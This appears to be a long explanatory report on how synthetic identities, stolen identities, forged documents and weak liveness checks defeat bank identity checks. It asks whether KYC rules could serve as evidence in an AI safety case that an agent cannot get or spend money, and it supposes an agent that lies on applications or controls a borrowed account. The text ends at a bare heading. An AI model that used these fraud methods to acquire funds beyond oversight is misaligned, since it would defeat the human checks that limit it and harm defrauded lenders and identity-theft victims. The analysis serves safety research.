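# How Fraudsters Get Past Financial Identity Checks, and What That Means for Limiting AI Agents

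## What the identity checks are, and why they are said to limit AI agents

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks and other financial firms to establish and verify who their customers are, both before and during the relationship. They are part of a wider set of anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which also require these firms to monitor customers' payments and report suspicions to the authorities. Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look lawful, and most ways of doing it require an account at some point. A launderer who has to open that account under their real name leaves a trail for investigators.

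The rules have recently also come up in arguments about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as web browsers, messaging apps and payment services to carry out multi-step tasks. One common view is that an agent could not hold or move money on its own, because no bank could accept it as a customer. On that view, laws aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists also limit what a misbehaving AI system could do.

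### Who has to run the checks

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. It adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 (FATF, 2012) and has amended them many times since, most recently in June 2026. Each country writes its own laws to meet the Recommendations, which do not bind banks directly, and adapts the measures to its legal and financial system. FATF then assesses the result.

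The United States has one of the older national versions. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers it. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for firms' AML programmes, covering internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made such programmes compulsory and added duties to identify customers. FinCEN later added "customer due diligence", which includes identifying the people who own a company.

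In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a thorough rewrite of the AML programme rules. The proposal lists the eleven kinds of firm they cover: banks, casinos and card clubs, money services businesses (such as money transmitters), securities brokers, mutual funds, insurers, futures brokers, dealers in precious metals and jewels, operators of credit card systems, loan and finance companies, and the government-sponsored housing lenders. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents are not on the list, although FATF's standards cover them.

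The set of firms covered by the rules also changes. FinCEN wrote a rule to cover investment advisers, then postponed its start to January 1, 2028, according to a footnote in the April proposal. In June 2026, FinCEN (2026) and four other federal regulators proposed that licensed issuers of payment stablecoins should have to identify their customers much as banks do. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. FATF had already extended its own standards to crypto exchanges and similar firms, which it calls "virtual asset service providers", in 2018 and 2019.

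In all these cases, the duty to check identity falls on a firm. No one has to check the identity of someone who keeps crypto under their own keys, with no company in between.

### Opening an account

Onboarding is the process by which a firm accepts a new customer and opens an account. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* sets the minimum for American banks. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number from an individual. A US person must give a taxpayer number, which for most people is their Social Security number. A foreigner can instead give the number of a passport or another government document.

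The bank must then verify the information it has collected. It may do this after opening the account, provided it happens "within a reasonable time". It may rely on documents, on other methods, or on both. Documents mean unexpired government identification with a photograph "or similar safeguard", such as a passport or driver's licence. Other methods include contacting the customer, comparing the details with a credit bureau or public database, and asking other financial institutions for references. Every bank must have a procedure for customers who never appear in person, and for accounts it opens without seeing any document. The rule's only reference to faces is the photograph on an identity document. Firms have added liveness checks to remote onboarding to help them meet the general standard. These checks test whether a face shown to a camera belongs to a person who is present rather than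 to a picture or a generated video.

That standard is a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", which the bank must meet only "to the extent reasonable and practicable". How thoroughly the bank checks depends on its own assessment of risk, which takes into account the kinds of account it offers, how people open them, its size, its location and its customer base. Its written procedures must cover what to do when it cannot form that belief: when to refuse the account, what the customer may do with it while checks continue, when to close it, and when to report the matter. The bank must also compare customers with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. It may rely on another regulated firm's identity check if that firm certifies each year, under contract, that it is doing the checks.

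Policymakers have recently pushed for more variation in how strictly firms check customers. In February 2025 FATF revised its standards to require countries to allow and encourage simpler measures where risk is low. Two months later the US Treasury Secretary said the department wanted to let firms explicitly "de-prioritize lower risks", according to the April 2026 proposal. Commenters on an earlier version of that proposal, from 2024, had asked FinCEN to make clear that an "effective" programme need not stop all financial crime. They mostly wanted relief from examiners, but they described the system accurately. The law makes a firm responsible for running a sensible process, and a firm can do that and still open an account for an impostor.

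Companies need a further step, since a company has no face or birth date either. A bank must identify and verify the beneficial owners, the people who actually own or control the company, whoever is named on its papers. FinCEN put this duty into a rule in 2016. *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, summarises three changes that FinCEN proposed on November 17, 2026. Banks would no longer have to collect the owners' details again when a company opens another account, which would make permanent a relief FinCEN had already granted. Banks could ask owners about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justified it. And banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authority issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, in place of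 a Social Security number. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

### After the account is open

From then on the firm must also carry out transaction monitoring, in which software and staff review payments for signs of crime. Typically the software compares a customer's payments with known patterns of laundering and with what the firm would expect of that customer, then raises alerts, many of them false, for a person to review. If the firm then suspects crime, it must send the authorities a suspicious activity report. The report is confidential, and the firm may not tell the customer about it. FATF's standards include a provision against this "tipping off". American banks also report large cash transactions, even when nothing about them looks suspicious.

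The identity checks and the monitoring depend on each other. A report about a suspicious payment helps an investigator far more if the name on the account leads to a real person. And the firm can judge whether a payment is unusual only if it has some idea of who the customer is.

### Four questions

Taken together, the controls amount to an attempt to answer four questions:

1. Does this identity exist?
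2. Is the applicant that person?
3. Is the account holder also its controller?
4. Is the money's movement innocent?

A firm checks whether an identity exists by comparing the applicant's details with outside records, such as a credit bureau's files. Criminals target this check with synthetic identities, which they assemble from real and invented details so that they don't match any one living person.

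In identity fraud, someone uses a real person's details without their consent to obtain an account or a product. Checking that the identity exists does not catch this, because the identity is real. The firm has to link the applicant to that identity, through a photograph, a physical document, a liveness check, or a call to a phone number that the real person is known to own.

Control is harder for a bank to see. The controller of an account is whoever directs it, regardless of whose name it is in. A money mule is a person whose account receives and passes on the proceeds of crime, with or without their knowledge. A rented account is a genuine account that its verified holder lets someone else operate, usually for a fee. In both cases the holder is a real person who applied in person and passed every check truthfully. The American identification rule does little to prevent this when the customer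 is an individual, because it requires the bank to identify the customer but not to find out who will give the instructions. For companies, the beneficial-owner rule is meant to fill this gap, and the usual way to get around it is a shell company with a stand-in owner.

A firm can settle in one sitting whether an identity exists and whether it belongs to the applicant. Who controls the account remains uncertain for as long as the account is open, since the holder can hand over a password the day after onboarding. Whether money is moving through the account for innocent reasons also remains uncertain for that long, and firms use transaction monitoring to check it.

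### The claim about AI agents

On March 9, 2026, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote on X that there would very soon be more AI agents than humans making transactions. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable. According to FinTech Weekly (2026), he reasons that agents cannot satisfy KYC requirements, while a crypto wallet needs only a private key, the secret number that authorises payments from it, and nobody verifies an identity when a key is created. He made the same point in another post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots*, and added that agents "can't wait three days for a wire".

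Armstrong was promoting crypto. Coinbase had launched a wallet product for agents the month before, and he presented the bank's refusal as a reason to use it, not as a safety measure. In the second half of his sentence, he names a way around the refusal. But the first half is the part that matters for limiting AI agents, and many people with no stake in crypto would accept it as fact.

The strongest form of the argument that identity checks limit AI agents is that software has no legal identity. It has no date of birth, home address, taxpayer number or passport. A bank must have these details before it opens an account, so an agent that applies honestly cannot complete the application. Checks that don't use documents don't help, because no credit bureau has a file on the agent. It also has no face to show in a liveness check. If it sets up a company, the bank will ask which people own the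 company. Bank staff cannot make an exception, because under the American rule only the bank's regulator, with the Treasury Secretary's agreement, can exempt a bank or a type of account. Even if an agent did get an account, transaction monitoring could still flag that its payments did not look like those of the customer on file.

The argument is appealing partly because it does not seem to depend on how capable the system is. Most limits on what AI can do are short-lived, because the next model writes better code or plans further ahead, but a more capable model would still have no date of birth. Identity checks also already exist in some form in most countries, with legal penalties for firms that neglect them, so AI developers would not have to build or maintain them.

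The claim that software "can't open a bank account" could mean that it cannot lawfully hold an account, or that it cannot control one by directing payments under whatever name the bank has on file. The safety argument depends on the second meaning, because a payment for computing power or hired labour has the same effect whoever's name is on the account. An agent bent on harm would also have no reason to apply honestly. For the argument to hold, the checks must therefore stop both applicants who lie and those who control an account borrowed from someone else. Criminals have been testing the checks in both ways for decades.

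### Safety cases and inability arguments

Such a claim belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers in safety-critical industries developed the method, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on adapting it to advanced AI, lists the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that now use it. A safety case applies to "a given application in a given operating environment", according to the standard definition quoted in the paper. Engineers are meant to maintain it for as long as the system exists, revising it when the system or its surroundings change.

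One way to make a safety case for an AI system is to argue that it could not cause a given harm even if it tried, which is called an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a current model in wide public use. Its main claim is that the model is "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to". To support this, the developer defines several red lines, each a dangerous capability, and provides evidence that the model does not cross them. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops the same type of argument for cyberattacks.

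The claim about bank accounts would sit one or two levels below the main claim. A developer might argue that its agent could not carry out some harmful project, even if it tried, because the project would take money for servers, materials or people's time. A supporting claim would be that the agent cannot get or spend money without a human who knows what it is for, and the KYC and AML rules would be the evidence for that. This is unusual evidence for an inability argument, because developers normally test the model and report what it failed to do. Here the model might be able to fill in the forms, forge the document and direct the payments, and the argument depends on banks catching it. The premise is therefore about the operating environment, and to support it a developer would need to know how often banks catch such attempts.

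## Synthetic identities: customers who do not exist

Checking an applicant's details against outside records is only as reliable as the records. An entry in a birth register starts with a real birth, but a credit file, which American lenders routinely consult, starts with an application for credit, and anybody can fill one in under the name of someone who never existed.

*Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), the Federal Reserve's first paper on the subject, distinguishes three ways to create a synthetic identity. A fraudster can invent every detail, alter a real person's details slightly, or mix real details with invented ones. The paper's example of the last method is "Sam", a married 30-year-old copywriter with two children and a Social Security number that belongs to a five-year-old.

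The Federal Reserve found almost as many definitions of synthetic identity fraud as there were experts. It brought 12 of them together, and in April 2021 it announced the definition they had agreed on. They defined synthetic identity fraud as combining items of personal information "to fabricate a person or entity" and using the result dishonestly for personal or financial gain. According to the Federal Reserve's web page *Synthetic Identity Fraud*, firms can choose whether to adopt the definition.

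The word "fabricate" rules out ordinary identity fraud. It is harder to classify a man with a ruined credit record who applies under his own name but with someone else's identification number, because he exists and may even mean to repay.

### How a credit file comes into being

A credit bureau collects lenders' reports on who has borrowed and who has repaid, and sells the resulting files to other lenders. When someone applies for a credit card, the lender sends an inquiry to one or more bureaus. If the applicant is invented, the bureau has no file on them, and the lender will typically refuse. But the inquiry also causes the bureau to open a file, because it assumes an unfamiliar applicant is new to credit. It keeps the file even if the lender refuses, so the next lender to inquire will find one.

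The bureaus probably can't avoid this entirely, because every honest borrower looks much like Sam when they first apply for credit.

The bureaus also presume that the first person to establish credit under a Social Security number is its rightful holder. Fraudsters therefore tend to use the numbers of people who are not borrowing, such as children, the elderly and the homeless. A child may not find out until applying for a student loan at 18, and must then prove to the bureau that the number is theirs. The Federal Reserve also lists refused disability benefits, rejected tax returns and errors in health records among the consequences.

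A file that contains one refused application is worth little until lenders add to it. Eventually some lender grants a small credit line, the maker repays on time, and the lender reports the repayments. Other lenders then see a customer who pays, and offer more. Some makers speed this up by having the identity added as an authorised user on the account of someone with good credit, whose history then improves the identity's own. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection firm, estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities had gained credit in this way. After months or sometimes years, the maker borrows up to the limit and disappears, which the industry calls a "bust-out".

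For most of that time, the lenders report accurately to the bureau, since payments on accounts in this name did arrive on time. But the file cannot show whether a person with that name exists. When a bank later compares a new application with the bureau's records, the name, birth date, address and Social Security number all match because the same fraudster supplied them in earlier applications. The comparison tests whether the details are consistent, not whether the customer exists. The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper says that these identities "often pass" KYC requirements.

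In the biggest case in that paper, the US Department of Justice charged 18 people in 2013 over a scheme that had run for about a decade. The ring had built more than 7,000 synthetic identities and used them to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards. It had also set up 80 sham companies, some of which supplied false repayments and backdated accounts to the credit bureaus that lenders relied on. The ring stole more than $200 million, or a little under $30,000 per identity. Some industry experts suspect that the true total was close to $1 billion.

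### Why the loss looks like an ordinary bad debt

When a fraudster steals a real person's identity, the victim sees strange charges on a statement and complains. When a synthetic customer defaults, nobody complains. The lender sees a customer who paid reliably for a year or two and then stopped, as a real customer might after losing a job. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) notes that lenders often discover the fraud only when their collections staff cannot find a person to pay the debt. Many lenders do not discover it even then, because an investigation may cost more than it recovers, and they write the loan off as a credit loss.

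A lender that records the loss as fraud can look for other accounts with the same number or address. If it records a credit loss instead, the credit bureaus delete the missed payments after seven years, and whoever created the identity can try to use it again.

Fraud software did not help much either, at least in 2019. ID Analytics estimated that models built to catch stolen identities failed to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants it suspected of being synthetic. The firm had an interest in a high number, and it was judging others' models against its own suspicions, since no one has a list of synthetic identities to test them against. A high miss rate is still plausible, because the models were designed to detect the hurried behaviour of a thief who must act before the victim notices, and someone using a synthetic identity can wait.

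The credit bureau TransUnion reported that, within a typical lender's portfolio, fewer than 30% of the accounts it thought were synthetic had ended in a write-off. The Federal Reserve concluded that the rest were "sleepers", synthetic accounts behaving normally for the time being. Some surely were, but others may have belonged to real people whom TransUnion wrongly suspected, and a lender could not have told the two apart by how the accounts were run.

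### Why this is largely an American problem

The Social Security Administration (SSA) began issuing numbers in the mid-1930s to track earnings and benefits. Banks, employers and other government agencies gradually adopted the number as a general identifier, although it is poor proof of identity because it rarely changes and many copies are in circulation. According to TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026), 78% of the American data breaches it tracked in 2025 exposed full Social Security numbers, the highest share since it began measuring in 2020.

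Until June 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number showed roughly where SSA had issued it, so a lender could notice when they did not fit the applicant's story. SSA then began assigning numbers randomly, partly to protect them from fraud, but the change removed the geographic clue from newly issued numbers and made it harder to tell a real number from an invented one. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities use a randomly assigned number.

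The Federal Reserve thinks synthetic identities are more common in the United States than elsewhere because American firms rely so heavily on fixed personal details of this sort. TransUnion's *Looking Ahead* describes a survey in which British businesses ranked synthetic identities and scams as the joint most common types of fraud, at 23% each. TransUnion sells identity checks in Britain, so it has an interest in the result. But Britain also has credit bureaus and no national identity card, so it would be odd if it had no synthetic identities.

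### What the official number check can confirm

Since June 2020, the Social Security Administration (SSA) has let financial firms check, for a fee, whether an applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number match its records. Congress ordered the service in 2018 to reduce synthetic identity fraud. The firm needs the applicant's signed consent, which can be electronic. SSA's system replies at once with a yes or a no, and indicates whether SSA has recorded the number holder's death. According to SSA's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*, a "no" now also identifies which detail failed to match.

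This check should catch Sam immediately, because SSA's records show that the number belongs to a five-year-old with another name. It should also catch a number that SSA has never issued. It does not detect impostors. The Social Security Administration (2020) said that the service "does not verify a person's identity", and its 2026 filing, *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)*, repeats that a match does not prove that people are who they claim to be.

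Use of the service is voluntary. According to the same filing, it had 21 subscribers and handled 58 million requests in the 2024 fiscal year. Subscribers can run checks for other firms, so more than 21 lenders benefit, but 21 subscribers is a small number for a country with thousands of banks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 16 firms why take-up was so low. GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) reports that ten found a "no" hard to interpret, because it could mean fraud, a typing error or a name that the applicant had never registered with SSA. Half disliked the consent forms, which can put customers off finishing an application. Half thought the fees were high, and several had cut back to checking only riskier customers or products.

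One firm pointed out that alternatives such as credit reports cost about half as much. That may be a sensible saving for a lender worried about typing errors, but the cheaper products are poor value against synthetic identities because they compare the applicant with files that earlier applications created.

SSA officials told GAO that their main goal was to recover the service's cost, which had reached $62 million by the end of fiscal year 2023, rather than expand its use. They had no measure of whether it reduced fraud. They also declined to reveal which detail had failed to match, saying that fraudsters could use the information to adjust their applications. SSA's *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025) cited GAO's audit in promising a cheaper and better service. SSA now tells firms which detail failed to match, but the firms may not tell the applicant.

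### What the loss estimates count

Published figures for synthetic identity fraud in the United States run from $182 million to $35 billion. Official bodies have repeated several figures that they did not produce. The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper took its figure from the consultancy Auriemma Group. In 2022, the Federal Reserve quoted a much larger figure when it released a collection of guidance for banks. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) relied on FiVerity, which runs an anti-fraud platform. GAO cited FinCEN's count of what firms had reported to FinCEN. Banking Exchange's *Lenders Increasingly Targeted by Fake Identity Scams* covered an earlier edition of TransUnion's figures. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* covered a study by the research firm Datos Insights and Mitek, which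 sells identity verification.

| Amount | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 2016 | Auriemma, via Federal Reserve | US lenders' losses, leaving out merchants' store cards and car lenders |
| $20 billion | 2020 | Outside estimate, via Federal Reserve | Losses of US financial institutions |
| $182 million | 2021 | FinCEN, via GAO | Suspected fraud in about 3,000 suspicious activity reports |
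| $35 billion | 2023 | FiVerity, via Boston Fed | All losses from synthetic identity fraud |
| $3.2 billion | Mid-2024 | TransUnion, via Banking Exchange | Lenders' exposure, meaning potential losses |
| $2.94 billion | 2025 | Datos Insights and Mitek, via Biometric Update | Losses on unsecured credit |
| $2.6 billion | End of 2025 | TransUnion | Lenders' exposure on car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans |

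TransUnion's figures measure exposure, the amount of credit that suspected synthetic identities have access to. Some of that credit may never turn into a loss. But exposure is measured on a single day, so a full year's losses could exceed it if fraudsters open and empty accounts quickly. The figures also cover only four kinds of credit, and only the accounts that TransUnion's proprietary formula flags.

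TransUnion's $2.6 billion and Datos's $2.94 billion for 2025 measure different things, though the totals are similar. About $1.6 billion of TransUnion's total is car loans, which the car secures. Datos counted only unsecured lending, which CFO Dive describes as credit cards, personal loans and other products without collateral. TransUnion's total for unsecured lending is about $1 billion, so Datos estimates that lenders lost roughly three times as much on unsecured credit during the year as TransUnion estimates was at risk at the end of it. Both could be right if the accounts turn over fast, but it is more likely that the two firms are counting different people.

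The growth from $6 billion to $35 billion is also less certain than it looks. Auriemma put the average loss at a little over $15,000 per case, while FiVerity's average is $90,000, according to the Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud*. Dividing each total by its average gives about 400,000 cases a year for both. This is rough because FiVerity's average predates its $35 billion total, but it suggests that nearly all of the apparent increase comes from the amount per case. Criminals may have begun taking six times as much per case, or Auriemma may have counted each defaulted account while FiVerity counted everything that one identity took from several lenders.

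FinCEN's $182 million, at the low end of the range, includes only what firms recognised and reported as synthetic identity fraud. GAO says it probably understates the cost, because many cases go undetected and are counted as credit losses.

FiVerity, Mitek and TransUnion, however, have a commercial reason to overstate the problem, because they all sell protection against it. Their figures may still be right, and outsiders could hardly produce better ones, since lenders and credit bureaus hold the data. But readers who see the $35 billion figure in a Federal Reserve publication may mistake it for the Federal Reserve's own finding. The Federal Reserve's guidance on reporting says that the scope of the problem is unclear and that the industry lacks a reliable total. It suggests that lenders review defaulted accounts to check whether each belonged to a real person. If most large lenders did this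 using the same definition, the range of estimates would narrow considerably.

It is currently disputed whether synthetic identity fraud is growing or shrinking. TransUnion's year-end totals rose from $2.0 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2024, then fell by about 16% in 2025. The 2024 figure has also changed, since Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) gave it as $3.3 billion. TransUnion suggests that makers of synthetic identities may be turning to less prepared targets, such as schools, hospitals and government programmes. Lenders may also have got better at refusing synthetic identities, or the identities may have become harder for TransUnion's formula to detect.

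Datos, by contrast, puts losses at $1.8 billion in 2020 and more than $3.1 billion in 2026. Biometric Update reports that Datos estimates annual growth at roughly 16%, but the study's own loss totals work out to about 10% a year.

### What generative AI has changed so far

Federal Reserve publications now warn that generative AI increases this kind of fraud. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* describes tools that can create many identities from one batch of stolen data, apply to several institutions, and adjust later applications after a refusal. *What Is Real?* describes AI then running the accounts and making payments that resemble an ordinary customer's. It also cites an industry report of eightfold worldwide growth in synthetic identity fraud in 2025. In a hypothetical example from TransUnion, one person with a form-filling AI agent commits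 a fraud that once needed ten people.

These are mostly descriptions of what the tools can do, and there is little evidence of what criminals have done with them. About 40% of the institutions in the Datos study said they were already seeing more attacks linked to AI, though a lender often can't tell how an applicant's story was created. In TransUnion's series, U.S. exposure rose most steeply during 2022, from $2.0 billion to $2.7 billion, before most people had used a chatbot. It then fell in the same year as the reported eightfold increase worldwide. These figures don't rule out a role for AI, since identities created in 2025 may not default until 2027, and a very convincing one would not appear in TransUnion's total.

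AI can save fraudsters labour, but a two-year repayment record still takes two years to build. One person with good software could, however, manage far more of these records at once. The Boston Fed argues that synthetic identities remain "shallow" compared with real people, who leave behind old email addresses, utility bills, fishing licences and fantasy football titles. Banks can train AI to look for this kind of depth, but they have to be careful because recent immigrants and people just out of prison can look shallow too.

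### What the maker ends up with

An undetected synthetic identity gives its maker a working account in the name of someone who does not exist. Most of the research treats this as a way to steal from lenders, but the Federal Reserve notes that such accounts can also receive and pass on money from scams and other crimes. Investigators who trace the payments find a name, an address and a date of birth, but no real person behind them. Criminals who use these accounts also avoid the risk that a real account holder will change their mind, talk to the police or keep the money.

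None of the loss estimates, including the $35 billion and $182 million figures, covers this use. An account that only takes in money and sends it on never defaults, so it doesn't show up as a credit loss, and TransUnion would not count it as exposure unless it came with a loan or a card. No one has published how many accounts invented people hold or how many of their applications banks refuse, and a safety case would need both numbers.

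The method is slow if the fraudster wants substantial credit, though, and a lender that pays for SSA's check can stop most of it at the application. A bank can also ask to see the customer, in which case someone has to come to a branch with false papers or get a forged or generated image past a remote check. But ID Analytics found that only about half of synthetic identities applied for credit through digital channels, and the Federal Reserve explains that some fraudsters apply in person because it makes the customer seem real.

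## Stolen identities, forged documents and fake faces

A thief who uses a real person's details doesn't need to build up a credit file, because the victim already has one. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2026), a statement to Congress, describes thieves using stolen details such as Social Security numbers to open financial accounts without the victim's knowledge.

Because the stolen details are genuine, the bank can catch the thief only by checking whether they belong to the applicant. In a branch, an employee can compare the passport photograph with the person holding it. Online, the bank tries to make the same comparison through the customer's phone.

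### A remote check, step by step

Firms design their remote identity checks differently, and the American rule allows this. A full check has five steps: the applicant's details, a picture of a document, a selfie, a liveness check and a code sent to a phone.

The applicant types in their details, and the firm compares them with outside records. A match is evidence of the applicant's identity only if other people don't know those details, and after years of data breaches they often do.

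Next, the applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or residence permit. Software reads the text and looks for signs of forgery. If it finds none, the firm knows only that the picture resembles one of a genuine document. The firm assumes that a forger could not have produced an equally good picture and that the picture came from the phone's camera. Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *FantasyID* that an attacker may be able to submit a digital file instead.

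The firm then compares the portrait on the document with a selfie. A match helps confirm the person's identity only if the portrait is the one the issuing authority put there.

The liveness check is meant to stop a thief from holding up a picture of the victim or playing a video. Like the document step, it relies on the firm receiving what the camera captured.

Finally, the firm texts a code to the applicant's phone. A correct reply shows that the applicant can read messages sent to that number at that moment. It is evidence of identity only if the firm knows from another source that the number belongs to the real person, and the phone company has not moved the number to someone else.

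The selfie match and the liveness check both depend on the document being genuine. If a forged licence carries the victim's name and the thief's own photograph, the faces match and a living person is present, so the thief passes both steps even when the software works perfectly. The two steps therefore add little to the document check when an impostor is willing to show their own face, though the impostor does risk giving the bank a picture of them. An applicant who can't or won't show a face has to beat the liveness check as well as the document check.

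### GAO's invented applicants

The fullest recent official test of identity checks covered a benefits programme rather than a bank. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports on undercover applications to the federal health insurance marketplace, where people in much of the United States buy subsidised private insurance. The government pays the subsidy directly to the insurer.

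GAO's investigators invented 20 people. In October 2024 they applied to the health insurance marketplace on behalf of four of them, giving Social Security numbers that the government had never issued and incomes that qualified for the subsidy. They made two applications on the marketplace's website and two by phone through insurance brokers. The marketplace approved all four for fully subsidised cover until the end of the year. For 2025 the investigators applied for all 20, and the marketplace approved 19.

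In total, the marketplace approved 23 of the 24 applications. It had not refused the remaining one, but the investigators dropped it after the broker handling it stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one of the 19 approvals for 2025 because GAO had not sent the requested proof of citizenship. In September 2025 the other 18 people still had cover, which cost the government more than $10,000 a month.

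The website's identity check asks applicants questions drawn from their credit reports. Both people who applied there in 2024 initially failed, as GAO had expected, because they had no credit reports. The investigators then sent in false identity documents, and the marketplace cleared both applicants to continue. GAO says it made the counterfeits with publicly available hardware, software and materials.

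The two who applied through brokers in 2024 never had to prove their identity. The brokers' software flagged their Social Security numbers as unverified, and the marketplace had begun that same month to require verifiable numbers on such applications. But each broker phoned the marketplace's call centre, and the applications went through with the invalid numbers.

Later checks were no stricter. The marketplace asked two of the four applicants for documents to support their Social Security number, citizenship and income, but set deadlines that fell after their coverage for the year had ended. In one case, it told GAO it had confirmed an applicant's income from documents GAO had never sent.

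GAO calls the results illustrative and warns against generalising from them to the whole enrolled population, let alone to banks. A bank might be expected to do better, because the marketplace exists to get people insured and insurers pay brokers for enrolling them. The marketplace also allows new enrolments under a Social Security number already in use, so that victims of identity theft can still get insurance. GAO found one number on more than 125 policies in 2023. A bank that lends to an impostor loses its own money, and any bank that accepts one may have to answer to its regulator.

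The automated checks flagged the invented applicants, but the process for handling exceptions then let them in. The same may happen at banks, which also need such a process because many honest people, such as recent immigrants with no credit file, fail automated checks. A customer who fails a database comparison will often have only documents to offer.

The weaknesses have also lasted for years. GAO got broadly the same results when it tested the marketplace for 2014 to 2016. According to a later GAO report, the agency that runs the marketplace was exploring new controls for 2027 enrolment but had not decided on any.

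### What Britain's fraud database records

Cifas is a British non-profit organisation through which nearly 800 firms in banking, retail, insurance, telecoms and other industries share fraud records in the National Fraud Database. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports that members recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud from January to June 2026, 9% more than in the same months of 2025. About 88,000 of these cases, or 68%, involved bank accounts or plastic cards. Most victims were 61 or older, but cases involving people aged 21 to 30 rose by 32%, the largest increase.

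The 130,000 cases are ones that members noticed, many of them in time to stop the fraud, so they are not all failures. Cifas credits its services with helping firms prevent more than £2.4 billion of losses in 2025. The database omits any fraud that nobody spotted. The figures also don't include the number of honest applications or successful impostors, and calculating a failure rate would require at least the number of successful impostors.

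A bank that gets better at detecting impostors may therefore record more cases. Stephen Dalton, Cifas's director of intelligence, said rising cases in the 2025 figures reflected better reporting as well as more offending. A fall in cases does not necessarily mean success either. Cifas's *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) shows that identity fraud fell 3% in 2025, to about 242,000 cases, which Cifas attributed to criminals moving into account takeover, where they hijack a victim's existing account. Cases involving bank accounts rose 10% in the same year.

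Account takeover gives a thief an account whose real owner has already passed the identity checks. Cifas members recorded nearly 40,000 takeovers in the first half of 2026. Some takeovers begin with an unauthorised SIM swap, in which a criminal gets the victim's phone number moved to the criminal's own SIM card. Codes texted to the victim then go to the criminal, so a firm that relies on those codes is also relying on the phone company's identity checks. Cifas reports that SIM swaps rose by 402% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, after a rise of 38% in 2025. Its announcement doesn't give the number of cases, so the total may still be small, but a fivefold increase suggests that criminals find the codes worth the effort.

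### How the products did under test

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has measured how well commercial products carry out the three steps that use pictures. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, vendors submitted systems to a test facility in Maryland, which published the results under code names. For each kind of error, DHS set a threshold and a stricter goal. The two errors that matter most are accepting a fake or an impostor and rejecting a genuine customer. Any system can avoid the first by rejecting everyone, so a low rate of one error means little unless the other is also low.

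The systems were best at matching faces. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that there were 1,632 volunteers. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, 10 of the 16 systems met every threshold and five met every goal. The strongest wrongly matched fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of faces. When impostors were demographically similar to the person they claimed to be, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level. Three systems rejected more than half of genuine matches.

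Document checks did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a test of seven systems on identity documents from Maryland and California and on fakes supplied through a DHS laboratory. Five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the threshold, and one of the two that met it still accepted just under 5.7% of them. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, only 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes. Only one system did reasonably well on both measures.

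Liveness checks came somewhere in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 12 "passive" systems and six "active" ones, which require the user to do something for the camera. Three active systems and one passive system met the threshold for stopping attacks. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% that DHS allowed. The best passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Results varied even more in an earlier DHS test. Biometric Update reported that four systems in that test stopped all attacks, while one had an error rate of 88% on attacks that used screens and printouts. The median error rate was 2%.

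A bank that chooses its supplier well can therefore buy a good face match and a good liveness check. It has far less choice of document checks, and the other two checks depend on them.

These rates describe single attempts on single products. A bank may add human review and database checks, which would lower them, but repeated attempts would raise a forger's odds. If each forged document had an independent 5.7% chance of acceptance, a forger would have better than even odds of at least one success after 12 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a forgery that fails once will probably fail again at a firm with the same software, and a firm that sees several may start looking for more. That is one reason for firms to share records through bodies such as Cifas. Still, a group that can produce forged licences in bulk has a better chance of getting one accepted than a thief with a single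 forgery.

The liveness trial measured "presentation attacks", meaning fakes shown to a camera. It did not measure attacks that submit a file in place of the camera's picture.

### What generated images have changed

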